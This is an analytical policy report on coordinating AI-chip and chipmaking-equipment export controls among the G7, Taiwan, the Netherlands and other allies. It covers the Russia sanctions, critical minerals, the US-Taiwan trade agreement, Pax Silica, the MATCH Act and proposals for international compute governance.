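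None of these sentences is legally binding, but a promise is easier to check if the governments say who will do what, and by when. The leaders did this for minerals at Evian, with a numerical target for 2030, but not for export controls in any of the six texts above. Even the Apulia commitment to strengthen controls names no product, buyer or deadline.

At Evian, the G7 leaders came closest to a commitment in the minerals declaration, where they "commit to working within the G7 and with partners" on technology control. A government could comply by attending a meeting. The sentence is about keeping mineral processors and the industries that use minerals competitive. It could cover a joint policy on technology such as magnet-making, but it does not mention chips.

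### Did members keep their 2024 promise?

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks each year whether members have kept their promises. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) assessed compliance with the Apulia commitment on export controls between 15 June 2024 and 15 May 2025.

The researchers divided the commitment into two parts. The first required members to strengthen their controls on materials, technology and research as technology advanced, and adding new goods to a national control list counted as strong action. The second required them to recognise the central role of the multilateral regimes, such as Wassenaar, and strong action here included bringing national rules into line with the regimes' standards. Verbal support alone counted as weak action.

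| Score | What the member did |
|---:|---|
| +1 | Strong action on both parts |
| 0 | Strong action on one part, or weak action on both |
| −1 | Weak action on one part only, or no action |

Seven of the eight members, counting the EU, scored +1. The United Kingdom scored 0. The average is 7 ÷ 8, or about 0.88. To turn this into a percentage, the group places it on a scale where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%:

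(0.875 + 1) ÷ 2 = 94%

The report's figure of 84% appears to be a misprint, since the G7 Research Group gives 94% for the same average in its chapter on supply chains.

The method measures activity, not its cause or effect, so a score of 94% does not establish close coordination. Much of Canada's credit came from its new controls on semiconductors and quantum computers. The government announced them on 19 June 2024, four days after the summit ended, so it must have prepared them beforehand. Rudolph and MacKellar also credit Canada with a new customs portal, which is for importers.

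The American score is harder to accept because the Commerce Department reportedly began limiting travel to Wassenaar meetings during the assessment period. The assessment also does not show whether the members controlled the same goods, so all eight could have scored +1 even if each had a different control list.

### The controls on Russia

The G7 has coordinated export controls most successfully against Russia. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada restricted exports of chips and other dual-use goods. The coalition grew to 39 economies, including South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. The G7 governments were at its core, but it also included the chip suppliers that the G7 lacks.

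When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to Russia, it encouraged other governments to adopt similar controls by exempting countries that did. Companies in those countries then dealt with their own licensing office instead of the one in Washington. The United States later made similar exemptions for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

The partners also needed a way to find the goods that still reached Russia. Trade statistics do not record the technical properties used in control lists, so the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain drew up a Common High Priority List using six-digit customs codes, which are the same worldwide. By February 2024 it had 50 codes, based largely on parts that Ukrainians had recovered from Russian weapons. The top tier has four codes, all for integrated circuits.

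With a shared list of product codes, officials in Tokyo and Berlin can search their trade data for the same product. If exports of processors to a small Central Asian country suddenly increase tenfold, both can ask who is buying them. Banks and manufacturers can also use the codes to screen their customers.

In February 2023 the G7 set up an Enforcement Coordination Mechanism to counter evasion of the sanctions, and later added a group for export controls. Officials there exchange information on smuggling networks and enforcement methods. On 24 September 2024 the members published their first joint guidance for companies, with warning signs of diversion and advice on how to respond. The EU meanwhile kept adding to its restrictions. Rudolph and MacKellar report that in June 2024 alone it put 61 more organisations on its export restriction list for supporting Russia's military industry.

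The Kyiv School of Economics estimated in January 2024 that Russian imports of goods on the common list had fallen only about 10% below their level before the sanctions. Most of these goods came through China and Hong Kong, often from Western brands. G7 foreign ministers called on China in November 2024 to stop exporting dual-use goods to Russia, and they were still condemning the trade in March 2025.

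Import values understate the controls' effect because Russia was paying more for each part. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised prices on controlled goods sold to Russia by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. At those prices, a budget that bought 100 components in 2021 would buy about 53 in 2024. The coalition did not cut Russia off, but it made Russian weapons production slower and more expensive, which has some value in a war.

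At Evian the G7 leaders promised to strengthen their sanctions on Russia, "including those on the oil and gas sectors". They did not mention export controls on dual-use goods.

### Why chips for China are different

The G7 members agreed on Russia because they all condemned the war it had started and wanted to deprive its army of parts. They have no such agreement on China, against which the United States also wants to protect its lead in AI.

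Giving up the Russian market for chips also cost very little. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said in 2022 that Russia bought less than 0.1% of the world's chips. China buys roughly a third, many of which its factories put into products for export. Russia retaliated by cutting gas supplies, at great cost to Europe. But China can restrict minerals that the chip and defence industries need, and several G7 economies sell it cars, machinery and many other goods.

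European law also helped the G7 coordinate against Russia. The EU imposed its export bans as sanctions, which bind all 27 member states once their governments agree unanimously. It has no comparable sanctions against China over AI chips. The war also gave G7 members a strong defence under the WTO security exception, but that defence would be much less certain for peacetime controls on China.

Advanced AI chips should in one respect be easier to restrict than the goods covered by sanctions on Russia. Russia could buy ordinary processors from thousands of dealers, and China was willing to supply many of the other goods it needed. If a coalition on AI chips included Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, there would be less risk of other suppliers replacing what it withheld. But it is difficult to get those governments to agree on a policy towards China, and a G7 communiqué does not do that.

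The enforcement methods would be easier to copy than the coalition. Officials who already trace processors through Central Asia could trace AI servers through Southeast Asia, but they would need to adapt the common list, because customs codes do not separate restricted Nvidia servers from unrestricted ones. They would also need cooperation from Malaysia and Singapore, which are not in the G7.

### The semiconductor contact group

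In their 2024 Apulia communiqué, the G7 leaders welcomed a Semiconductors Point of Contact Group, meant to improve coordination on "issues impacting the semiconductor industry". They mentioned it in a passage on resilient supply chains, not one on export controls.

The group's public activities fit that purpose. On 3 June 2025 it held a forum in Canada for officials, companies and academics on secure supply chains and joint innovation, according to Semiconductor Digest's *G7 representatives gather in Markham and Toronto to strengthen global semiconductor partnerships*. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers welcomed the continuation of its work.

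A contact group of this kind can help governments warn one another of shortages or compare subsidy plans. Members could also use it to discuss technical thresholds before each writes its own rule. But it has no public mandate to agree on which goods or buyers to control.

### Minerals as a test of cooperation

G7 members have gone much further on critical minerals, which they need and whose export China restricts. At Evian they promised to reduce their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to under 60% by 2030, and to 50% as soon as possible after that. Ministers were to set targets for other minerals by the end of 2026.

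The 60% target is demanding. If the members depend on China for about 90% of what they use, roughly in line with its share of world refining, other suppliers would have to raise their share from about 10% to more than 40% by 2030. The leaders counted 195 projects announced since the start of 2026, with €64 billion of investment from G7 and partner countries across all critical minerals. Mines and refineries take much longer to build than to announce, so these figures are not yet evidence of new supply.

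To coordinate the work, the leaders created a Critical Minerals Resilience and Production Alliance, which they described as non-binding. Like-minded countries can join if the participants approve. A connected platform is to share information on stockpiles, run emergency exercises and monitor progress. The International Energy Agency and the OECD are to supply data and early warnings, which partly makes up for the G7's lack of a secretariat.

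The alliance addresses two of the five coordination tasks, sharing information and sharing costs, more than the G7's chip work does. Its members plan to combine their demand and to mobilise public and private money for new plants. But they have not agreed on the most contentious measures, and the leaders said only that they would continue to explore price floors, quotas, joint purchasing and subsidies for producers whose costs exceed the market price.

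Cooperation is easier here because governments are paying companies to produce more, whereas a chip control requires companies to sell less. A Japanese magnet maker gains from a new refinery in Australia, but Tokyo Electron gains nothing directly when Applied Materials loses a Chinese customer if Tokyo Electron has to stay out of the Chinese market too.

The minerals work could still make chip controls easier to coordinate later. A government that can buy gallium or dysprosium outside China has less to fear from Chinese retaliation if it joins a restriction on chipmaking machines. The effect will take years and depends on the new refineries opening.

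### Access to American models

On 12 June 2026, three days before the Evian summit, the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. This turned the members' attention from Chinese restrictions to an American one. Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that Anthropic shut both models down worldwide without advance notice.

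Bitter describes an order to suspend the models. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), President Trump told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Both accounts can be true if the company could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Mythos was a particular concern because it is very good at finding software flaws, which helps attackers as well as the defenders who repair them.

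The restrictions were brief, but they affected allies as well as rivals. A French bank could buy advanced American chips without a licence but still lose access to an American model overnight. It would have no way to apply for access and nobody in Paris to appeal to.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the G7 leaders on 17 June, together with executives from AI companies in the other G7 countries and India. Access to American models was one of the main subjects, along with regulation and security, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use advanced American models despite the restrictions, partly to improve their cyber defences.

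Two of the executives had proposals of their own. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a trade framework for chips that would exclude China, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a forum for testing advanced models. The official texts and the accounts of the meeting show how far each idea got:

| Idea | Result at Evian |
|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central banks discuss the risks and benefits of AI | Adopted in the growth statement |
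| The G7 cyber expert group shares more information on advanced models | Adopted, "as appropriate" |
| Common methods for assessing AI models | Agreed by the leaders, according to Bitter |
| "Trusted partners" scheme for access to American models | Discussed |
| Chip trade framework without China | Proposed by Amodei |
| Forum for testing advanced models | Proposed by Altman |

The leaders came closest to Altman's idea. Bitter quotes them as agreeing to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. A testing forum would also need staff, access to the models and a decision on who could see the results.

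Amodei's framework addresses the coordination of chip controls more directly, but would be much harder to set up. It would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and its members would have to defend excluding China under WTO law. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially if they had fewer chips. Governments whose companies would lose sales, such as the Dutch government, therefore have good reason to ask for an independent estimate of the security benefit, though Anthropic's commercial interest is not an argument against the framework.

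Europe responded by asking for access to American technology while trying to reduce its dependence on it. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the executives that Europeans' use of the best models was in the interest of both the EU and the United States. She also praised American efforts to make companies introduce the models responsibly. The Commission had meanwhile proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies and planned large computing centres of its own. If the American government wants its allies to rely on American technology, it has to persuade them that it will not suddenly cut off access, and the June order made that harder.

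President Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks, but a month after the summit Bitter still described the trusted-partner programme only as a reported initiative. The American remote access rule of November gave G7 companies no general preference. It exempts American-owned data centres in countries such as Malaysia, but not French-owned or Japanese-owned ones.

The United States could use its G7 presidency in 2027 to turn the trusted-partner idea into a written agreement, with conditions that allies could meet and some notice before it withdrew access. For chip supply chains, however, Washington already has Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that includes South Korea.

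## Alignment through trade deals and pressure on allies

Pax Silica is one of four ways the United States has tried to get allies to share its chip controls. American officials have also negotiated privately with the Netherlands and Japan, and have written export-control clauses into trade agreements. Members of Congress now want to set allies a deadline, after which the United States would require US export licenses for their chipmaking machines.

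### The Dutch and Japanese rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American equipment to China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could still supply those factories. Over the next few months, American officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their companies' sales too. In January 2023 the three governments reportedly reached an understanding, which they never published, and the Netherlands and Japan then each wrote its own rule.

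Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023 and added 23 kinds of equipment to the country's control list, including eleven for depositing layers of material, four for lithography and three for etching. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and covered some deposition machines and ASML's better immersion machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light shone through a film of water. ASML's more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines had never gone to China, because the Dutch government had not granted a licence.

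| | United States, 2022 | Japan, 2023 | Netherlands, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named target | China | None | None |
| Licensing policy | Presumed refusal for Chinese-owned advanced factories | Case by case, with simpler licences for 42 friendly countries and regions | Case by case |
| Limits on citizens' work for Chinese chipmakers | Yes | No | No |

A Dutch or Japanese official could therefore approve a sale that BIS would have refused. The thresholds differed too. The Dutch rule covered immersion machines that can align successive layers of a chip to within 1.5 nanometres. Two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, fell just outside it, although a factory can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes.

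BIS closed this gap itself in October 2023. It extended American controls to machines with an alignment error of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. It also set the permitted share of American content at zero, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a Dutch machine under American law. But BIS exempted machines from any country with its own controls on them. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its rule to the two models, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export them.

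In 2024 Japan extended its export controls to certain electron microscopes and the technology for an advanced type of transistor, and in April 2025 the Netherlands added more measuring and inspection equipment to its own controls.

The talks produced controls within a year, which neither Wassenaar nor the G7 could have done. The controls were less voluntary than they looked, since the Dutch adopted the 2.4-nanometre threshold only after BIS imposed it on them. They also took effect slowly enough for Chinese buyers to prepare. The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023, almost six months before its rule took effect, and ASML held licences to ship some machines until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24% in the second quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML attributed much of the rise to old orders for less advanced production, so stockpiling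 was probably only part of the reason.

### What Taiwan agreed to

The United States asked more of Taiwan in a written trade agreement, which the two sides concluded on 12 February 2026 through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). These offices stand in for embassies.

Article 5.2 of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* requires Taiwan to "align with export controls in force" in the United States and to ensure that nobody backfills or undermines them. Taiwan must also write new rules to stop advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and must be able to punish violations with fines and prosecutions. It must begin legal reforms to allow catch-all controls for general security reasons. These controls let officials require a licence for unlisted goods if they are worried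 about the buyer or the use.

The agreement does not define "align". Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, asks what the word requires, and the agreement's text supports at least three readings. The narrowest requires Taiwan to control the same goods as the United States. A broader one also requires it to refuse the same buyers, and the broadest requires it to follow every later change in the American rules as well.

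The wording of Article 5.2 favours the broadest reading on timing. It refers to American controls "in force", which suggests whatever controls the United States has at any given time. The article does not call them "existing" controls, a term the agreement defines as those in effect on the day it enters into force. On that reading, Taiwan would have to respond to rules such as the one on remote access, which BIS issued nine months after the agreement and on which Taiwan had no vote.

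The text is weaker on buyers. Taiwan must "cooperate and regularly consult" with the United States "with a view to restricting" its citizens' dealings with companies on the American Entity List. Taiwan could consult for years without restricting dealings with every listed company. Under its own law, it had already added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

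One odd clause calls for Taiwan to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule, which brings most chips made by TSMC under American law. If Taiwan copied the rule literally, it would claim authority over goods made abroad with Taiwanese technology, and it is hard to see why Washington would want that. The clause makes more sense if it means that Taiwan should require its own licence for the same chips and destinations. A Taiwanese dealer who ignored BIS would then also be breaking Taiwanese law, and Taiwanese customs officers could seize the shipment, which BIS has no officers in Taiwan to do. Yee notes that chips made by TSMC have already reached Huawei despite the American rules.

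If BIS licenses the sale of H200s to a Chinese company, Taiwan could still refuse its own licence without undermining an American control. The clause about backfilling therefore sets a minimum standard that Taiwan is free to exceed.

In return, the United States agreed to reduce its additional tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies also pledged to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. The United States promised little on export controls. It "may" take Taiwan's cooperation into account when administering its own. Another article lets it impose new tariffs to protect its economic or national security, so Taiwan could rewrite its laws and still lose part of what it received for doing so.

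If one side thinks the other has broken the agreement, it can act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". No panel or arbitrator decides who is right. Either side can leave on six months' notice.

The agreement takes effect the day after the second side gives notice that it has completed its domestic procedures. ABS News Service's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) noted in February that Taiwan's legislature still had to review the text. Taiwan's Office of the President presented the two sides as largely agreeing on tighter controls on key technologies. Even without the agreement, Taiwan has an unusually strong reason to cooperate, since it depends on American help to deter a Chinese attack.

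### Malaysia's version

Malaysia signed a similar trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, also subject to domestic procedures on both sides. Malaysia agreed to align with American unilateral export controls and to prevent its companies from supplying what those controls stop American companies from selling. The clause is shorter than Taiwan's and does not cover the foreign direct product rule or catch-all powers. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips in July 2025.

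Malaysia's experience in late 2026 suggests that an alignment clause can do little without information. More than a year after the signing, Malaysia still had to ask Washington who was importing Nvidia's chips, and the two governments were still negotiating over chips made in Malaysia.

Taiwan's clause may work better than Malaysia's, even if both make the same promise, because Taiwanese officials supervise a few large manufacturers, while Malaysian officials have to watch many importers and more than a hundred data-centre projects.

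### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists seven original signatories of the coalition's Declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the Declaration had 25 signatories.

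The Netherlands' status in Pax Silica is unclear. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts it among the founders, but ITIF does not include it in the first seven members. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists it, along with the EU and Canada, among the launch summit's participants. The EU as a whole joined in June 2026, when the Commission signed on its behalf (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan also takes part. Pax Silica therefore includes more of the important chip suppliers than the G7 does.

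The members of Pax Silica have promised each other very little. The Declaration states shared aims, such as making supply chains more secure and reducing dependence on countries that might exploit it. It contains no common control list and does not oblige anyone to refuse a sale. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports that critics find the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object to the absence of Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. For chips, that view is reasonable given who the members are, but the group has not yet produced a policy.

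In November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration to prevent the unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that they will set up five working groups but are not introducing trade restrictions for now.

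The ten signatories include Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, through which a great deal of AI hardware passes, so shared enforcement could have some value. But the EU, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Malaysia and Indonesia did not sign. A server could therefore travel from a Taiwanese factory to China through Malaysia without passing through a signatory.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises questions about how the United States will finance and supervise them. These sums are unlikely to be large enough to change any government's position on China.

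### The letter to 35 partners

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would make Pax Silica more exclusive, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. The letter was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed an AI Opportunity Statement in June, a separate and looser text about expanding access to AI. It said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned the countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives.

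President Xi launched China's rival initiative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July. According to Stanciuc, only Kazakhstan belonged to both camps. A country that joined the Chinese body would lose access to investment opportunities reserved for members of the American one. A harsher clause of the same kind in Taiwan's trade agreement lets the United States end the agreement and restore the tariff if Taiwan signs a new free trade agreement with China.

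The letter concerned membership of organisations, which is a poor guide to where chips go. A government could stay out of the Chinese body and still do nothing about smuggling, while Kazakhstan could in principle inspect every shipment. The demand may also drive away some of the countries whose customs services the coalition needs most, because states that trade heavily with both powers have good reasons not to choose between them. On the other hand, partners need to trust one another to share intelligence about smugglers, and a member that also worked on AI policy with Beijing might make that harder.

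### How the MATCH Act would work

The fourth route does not depend on an ally's consent. In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The original bill would have banned sales of DUV immersion machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The original bill gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.

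The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The amended version considered there, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allowed 240 days and left more of the details to American agencies. It sets out the following steps:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, the agencies identify "chokepoint" machines, broadly those for which China and other countries of concern have no comparable product in volume. They also identify the factories in those countries that make advanced chips.
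2. American diplomats ask allied suppliers to control these machines for the whole of each country of concern, to presume refusal of any sale to the listed factories, and to require a licence for servicing equipment there.
3. By day 240, the agencies either certify to Congress that all allied suppliers have done this or list those that have not.
4. Without that certification, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to machines from the listed allies.

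The Commerce Secretary can postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is already taking verifiable steps. If an ally complies later, the United States can lift its controls on machines from that country. It must restore them within 60 days if it finds that the ally has weakened its rules, including by granting licences too generously. The act would expire after five years.

The bill suggests several legal ways to control foreign-made machines. One is to restrict how foreign manufacturers use American components. The bill gives the example of DUV light sources, and ASML makes its own at a subsidiary in San Diego. The bill's definition of covered goods also includes any foreign product with a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, and almost every modern machine contains such a chip.

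This mechanism resembles what BIS did in October 2023, when it controlled exports of two Dutch models until the Dutch did so themselves. But BIS chose to act then, whereas the MATCH Act would compel the Commerce Department to act. An ally would also have to match American decisions about buyers as well as the list of goods. CoCom's members also had a say in one another's licences, but each of them could veto an American sale. The MATCH Act would give allies no veto over sales by Applied Materials or Lam Research.

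The deadline may be too short for some allies. In 2023 Japan needed 114 days from announcing its rule to putting it into force, and the Netherlands needed 177, in both cases after months of talks. A period of 150 days would have been too short for the Dutch. The committee's deadline is 240 days, but allies might not know which machines were on the list until day 90, which would again leave 150.

### The sponsors' case

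The MATCH Act's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, wants to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, according to his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). The advocacy group FDD Action endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), stressing that the Netherlands and Japan can still sell Chinese chipmakers equipment that American companies are barred from selling. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes ASML and the Japanese lithography makers Nikon and Canon as the bill's primary targets, and says the bill is partly meant to make the market fairer for American producers.

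The argument about backfill is sound. The chokepoint test makes the bill better targeted than a general ban, which would also cover equipment that China could replace because Chinese companies already make it well.

The commercial aim is harder to defend. The committee's version forbids the Secretary from using the 60-day extension in a way that "would harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to allied ones. Congress can reasonably worry about an American company losing a sale to a Dutch one, but that loss does not threaten American security. China could cite the passage in a WTO dispute as evidence of a trade motive, and the Dutch government could cite it in Washington.

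### A place in the defence bill

Congress rarely passes a trade bill of this kind alone, so supporters attached this one to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the text negotiators had agreed on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the text included the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, aims to block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months.

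The inclusion was still in doubt that morning, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might postpone the act until the following year. A similar attempt had failed in 2025, when Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove another chip bill from the defence package. This time Huang's testimony, and accusations that an Nvidia customer had diverted chips to China, increased support for all three bills.

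Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, expected the House to vote on the defense bill as early as that week. At that point, both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it.

### ASML's exposure and Europe's objections

In 2025 Chinese customers accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales, or about €9.52 billion. The company expected the share to fall to about 20% in 2026, which would be roughly €6.5 billion if total sales stayed at the 2025 level. The MATCH Act would not end all of these sales, since ASML also sells China older machines that might not count as chokepoints.

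Restricting servicing could matter as much as restricting sales of new machines. ASML earned €8.19 billion worldwide in 2025 from maintaining and upgrading machines already in use, about a quarter of its sales. A ban on repairs and spare parts would gradually reduce what a Chinese factory already produces, while a ban on new machines only stops it from growing. The servicing clause is therefore one of the bill's strongest provisions and one of the most provocative for China.

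The Dutch government campaigned against the bill throughout November. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it" and that the priority was to remove the act from the defence bill, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua still gave the deadline as 150 days, as in the original bill. Ten Dutch members of parliament proposed a motion asking the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

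Other Europeans joined in. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December. President Macron, standing beside him, did not name the United States but asked Europeans to show solidarity with any member state under economic pressure. Reuters and Bloomberg reported these remarks, and Chen (2026) collected them in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

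Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls had "no leakage". He and the MATCH Act's American sponsors may both be right, because they define leakage differently. If the Dutch government licenses an immersion machine for a Chinese factory, the sale breaks no European rule, but it is the kind of sale the Act is meant to stop. The two sides disagree about which Chinese factories are dangerous, and better enforcement of existing European rules would not resolve that.

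France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all EU instruments remained available, but that Paris would not "react impulsively". The most powerful is probably the 2023 anti-coercion instrument, which lets the EU restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. It takes months to use and needs broad support among the member states, some of which have no chip industry and depend heavily on American military protection. Threatening to use it is useful in negotiations, but ASML could not count on it to maintain its supply of American components.

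### The four routes and the five tasks

| Task | Dutch and Japanese rules | Trade agreements | Pax Silica | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled items | Similar lists, negotiated | Partner follows the American list | No list | American agencies decide |
| Permitted recipients | Each government decides | Partly aligned | No rule | Allies must presume refusal for listed factories |
| Information and enforcement | Informal contacts | Partner must enforce; little shared data | Working groups planned | Agencies report to Congress |
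| Costs | No published compensation | Tariff cut | Small proposed fund | No compensation |
| Disputes | Diplomacy | Consultations, then each side acts alone | No procedure | Ally complies or the controls stay |

The MATCH Act would achieve the most on the first two tasks because it does not require agreement on either. It would do worst on costs. The committee's version would require American agencies to assess what "additional incentives" allies might need, but it provides no money for those incentives. In the earlier example of two countries that sell the same machines, the second country would lose all its sales and receive nothing.

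It could also make the third task harder. To judge whether the Dutch were granting licences too generously, American officials would need to know what the Dutch had licensed, and much of that information is confidential. A government that expects Washington to use its licensing records against it has little reason to share them. Under the negotiated rules, officials who trust one another can share this information, but they cannot block each other's sales.

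The threat of American controls helped move the Dutch threshold in 2024, and a legal deadline could make the next round of talks much faster. But allies concede more readily when they expect the United States to keep its side of the bargain, and the H200 sales have weakened that expectation. Jetten planned to raise the bill with American officials at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. By then, the Dutch might have to negotiate over how the Commerce Department would apply it.

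## Proposals for a regime for compute

The MATCH Act would make allies follow American decisions about chipmaking machines. Other proposals would have governments write the rules together and check one another's compliance. One is a club of supplier countries that would withhold chips jointly. Another is a treaty that would supply chips to countries that accept safeguards on their use. The most ambitious would limit chip production and AI training worldwide, including in China.

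### A suppliers' club

CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* outlined a suppliers' club in 2022, soon after the first American chip rules. The club would include the chip-producing countries in Wassenaar, along with Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which are outside it. Members would agree on a list of advanced technologies, notify one another before exporting them, and coordinate customs and end-user checks. A later proposal, the "Tech Control Alliance", would be a standing body that also shares licence data, works jointly to recruit other countries, and updates its list as technology changes instead of once a year.

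A 1990s example from CSIS shows why advance notice matters. When China launched Project 909 to develop its own chips, manufacturers in Japan, the Netherlands and Germany sold it sensitive equipment before American officials had finished discussing their own companies' licence applications. Advance notice would have let Washington object in time, but it would not have stopped the sales unless the members had also agreed to respect one another's refusals. The Australia Group already has a rule of this kind, under which a member consults the government that refused a sale before approving an essentially identical one.

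A club without Russia would probably have to be a new organisation. An American official quoted in Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering ‘what comes next’ for multilateral export control regimes* said that Wassenaar has no way of removing a member. Wolf and Weinstein saw an opportunity in the response to Russia, because allies had changed their export control laws to pursue strategic aims beyond the four regimes for the first time since the Cold War.

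Governments have found it harder to agree on China. Some observers called Chip 4, a working group of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, a "rough draft" of a chip regime. China-US Focus expected Chip 4's members to agree on supply chains more easily than on tougher controls against Beijing. Pax Silica has more members but still no control list.

Members would benefit mainly because their companies would compete under the same rules and could plan further ahead. This appeals to Applied Materials, which already faces strict rules, but Tokyo Electron would have to give up sales. CSIS expects limits on American software and tools to make partners comply, and it proposes no formal penalty for a member that licenses too freely. The club would therefore still depend partly on the pressure that allies resent.

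### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Belfield models a proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, countries may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under Belfield's agreement, members could export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards.

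To comply, a state would regulate AI development at home. Developers would have to give notice of their largest training runs, protect their models against theft and let outsiders test them. Data-centre operators would have to report large clusters and large rental jobs. The export restrictions would cover only data-centre AI chips, which make up about 1 in 400,000 chips, and the advanced equipment needed to make them. The agreement could begin with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

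Belfield would introduce the system in four phases:

1. Each chip gets a unique identifier, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip disappears. Auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
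4. Members stop supplying states that remain outside the AI agency's safeguards.

States that complied could buy chips and share in the agency's research, while a state that broke the rules would lose access to new chips until it complied again. Stockpiling would protect a violator for only a few years, because each generation of chips is much better than the last.

This design has the best rule of the three for who may receive chips, because eligibility depends on what a country does. A state outside the agreement could therefore qualify to join, as it could under the conflict diamonds scheme. But American policy has weakened the offer since Belfield made it. In 2024 Belfield could argue that the agreement would offer China a way out of a total ban on advanced chips. The United States has since licensed sales of H200s to China in return for a fee, and China has little reason to admit inspectors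 if it can buy chips without doing so.

### A worldwide limit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt.

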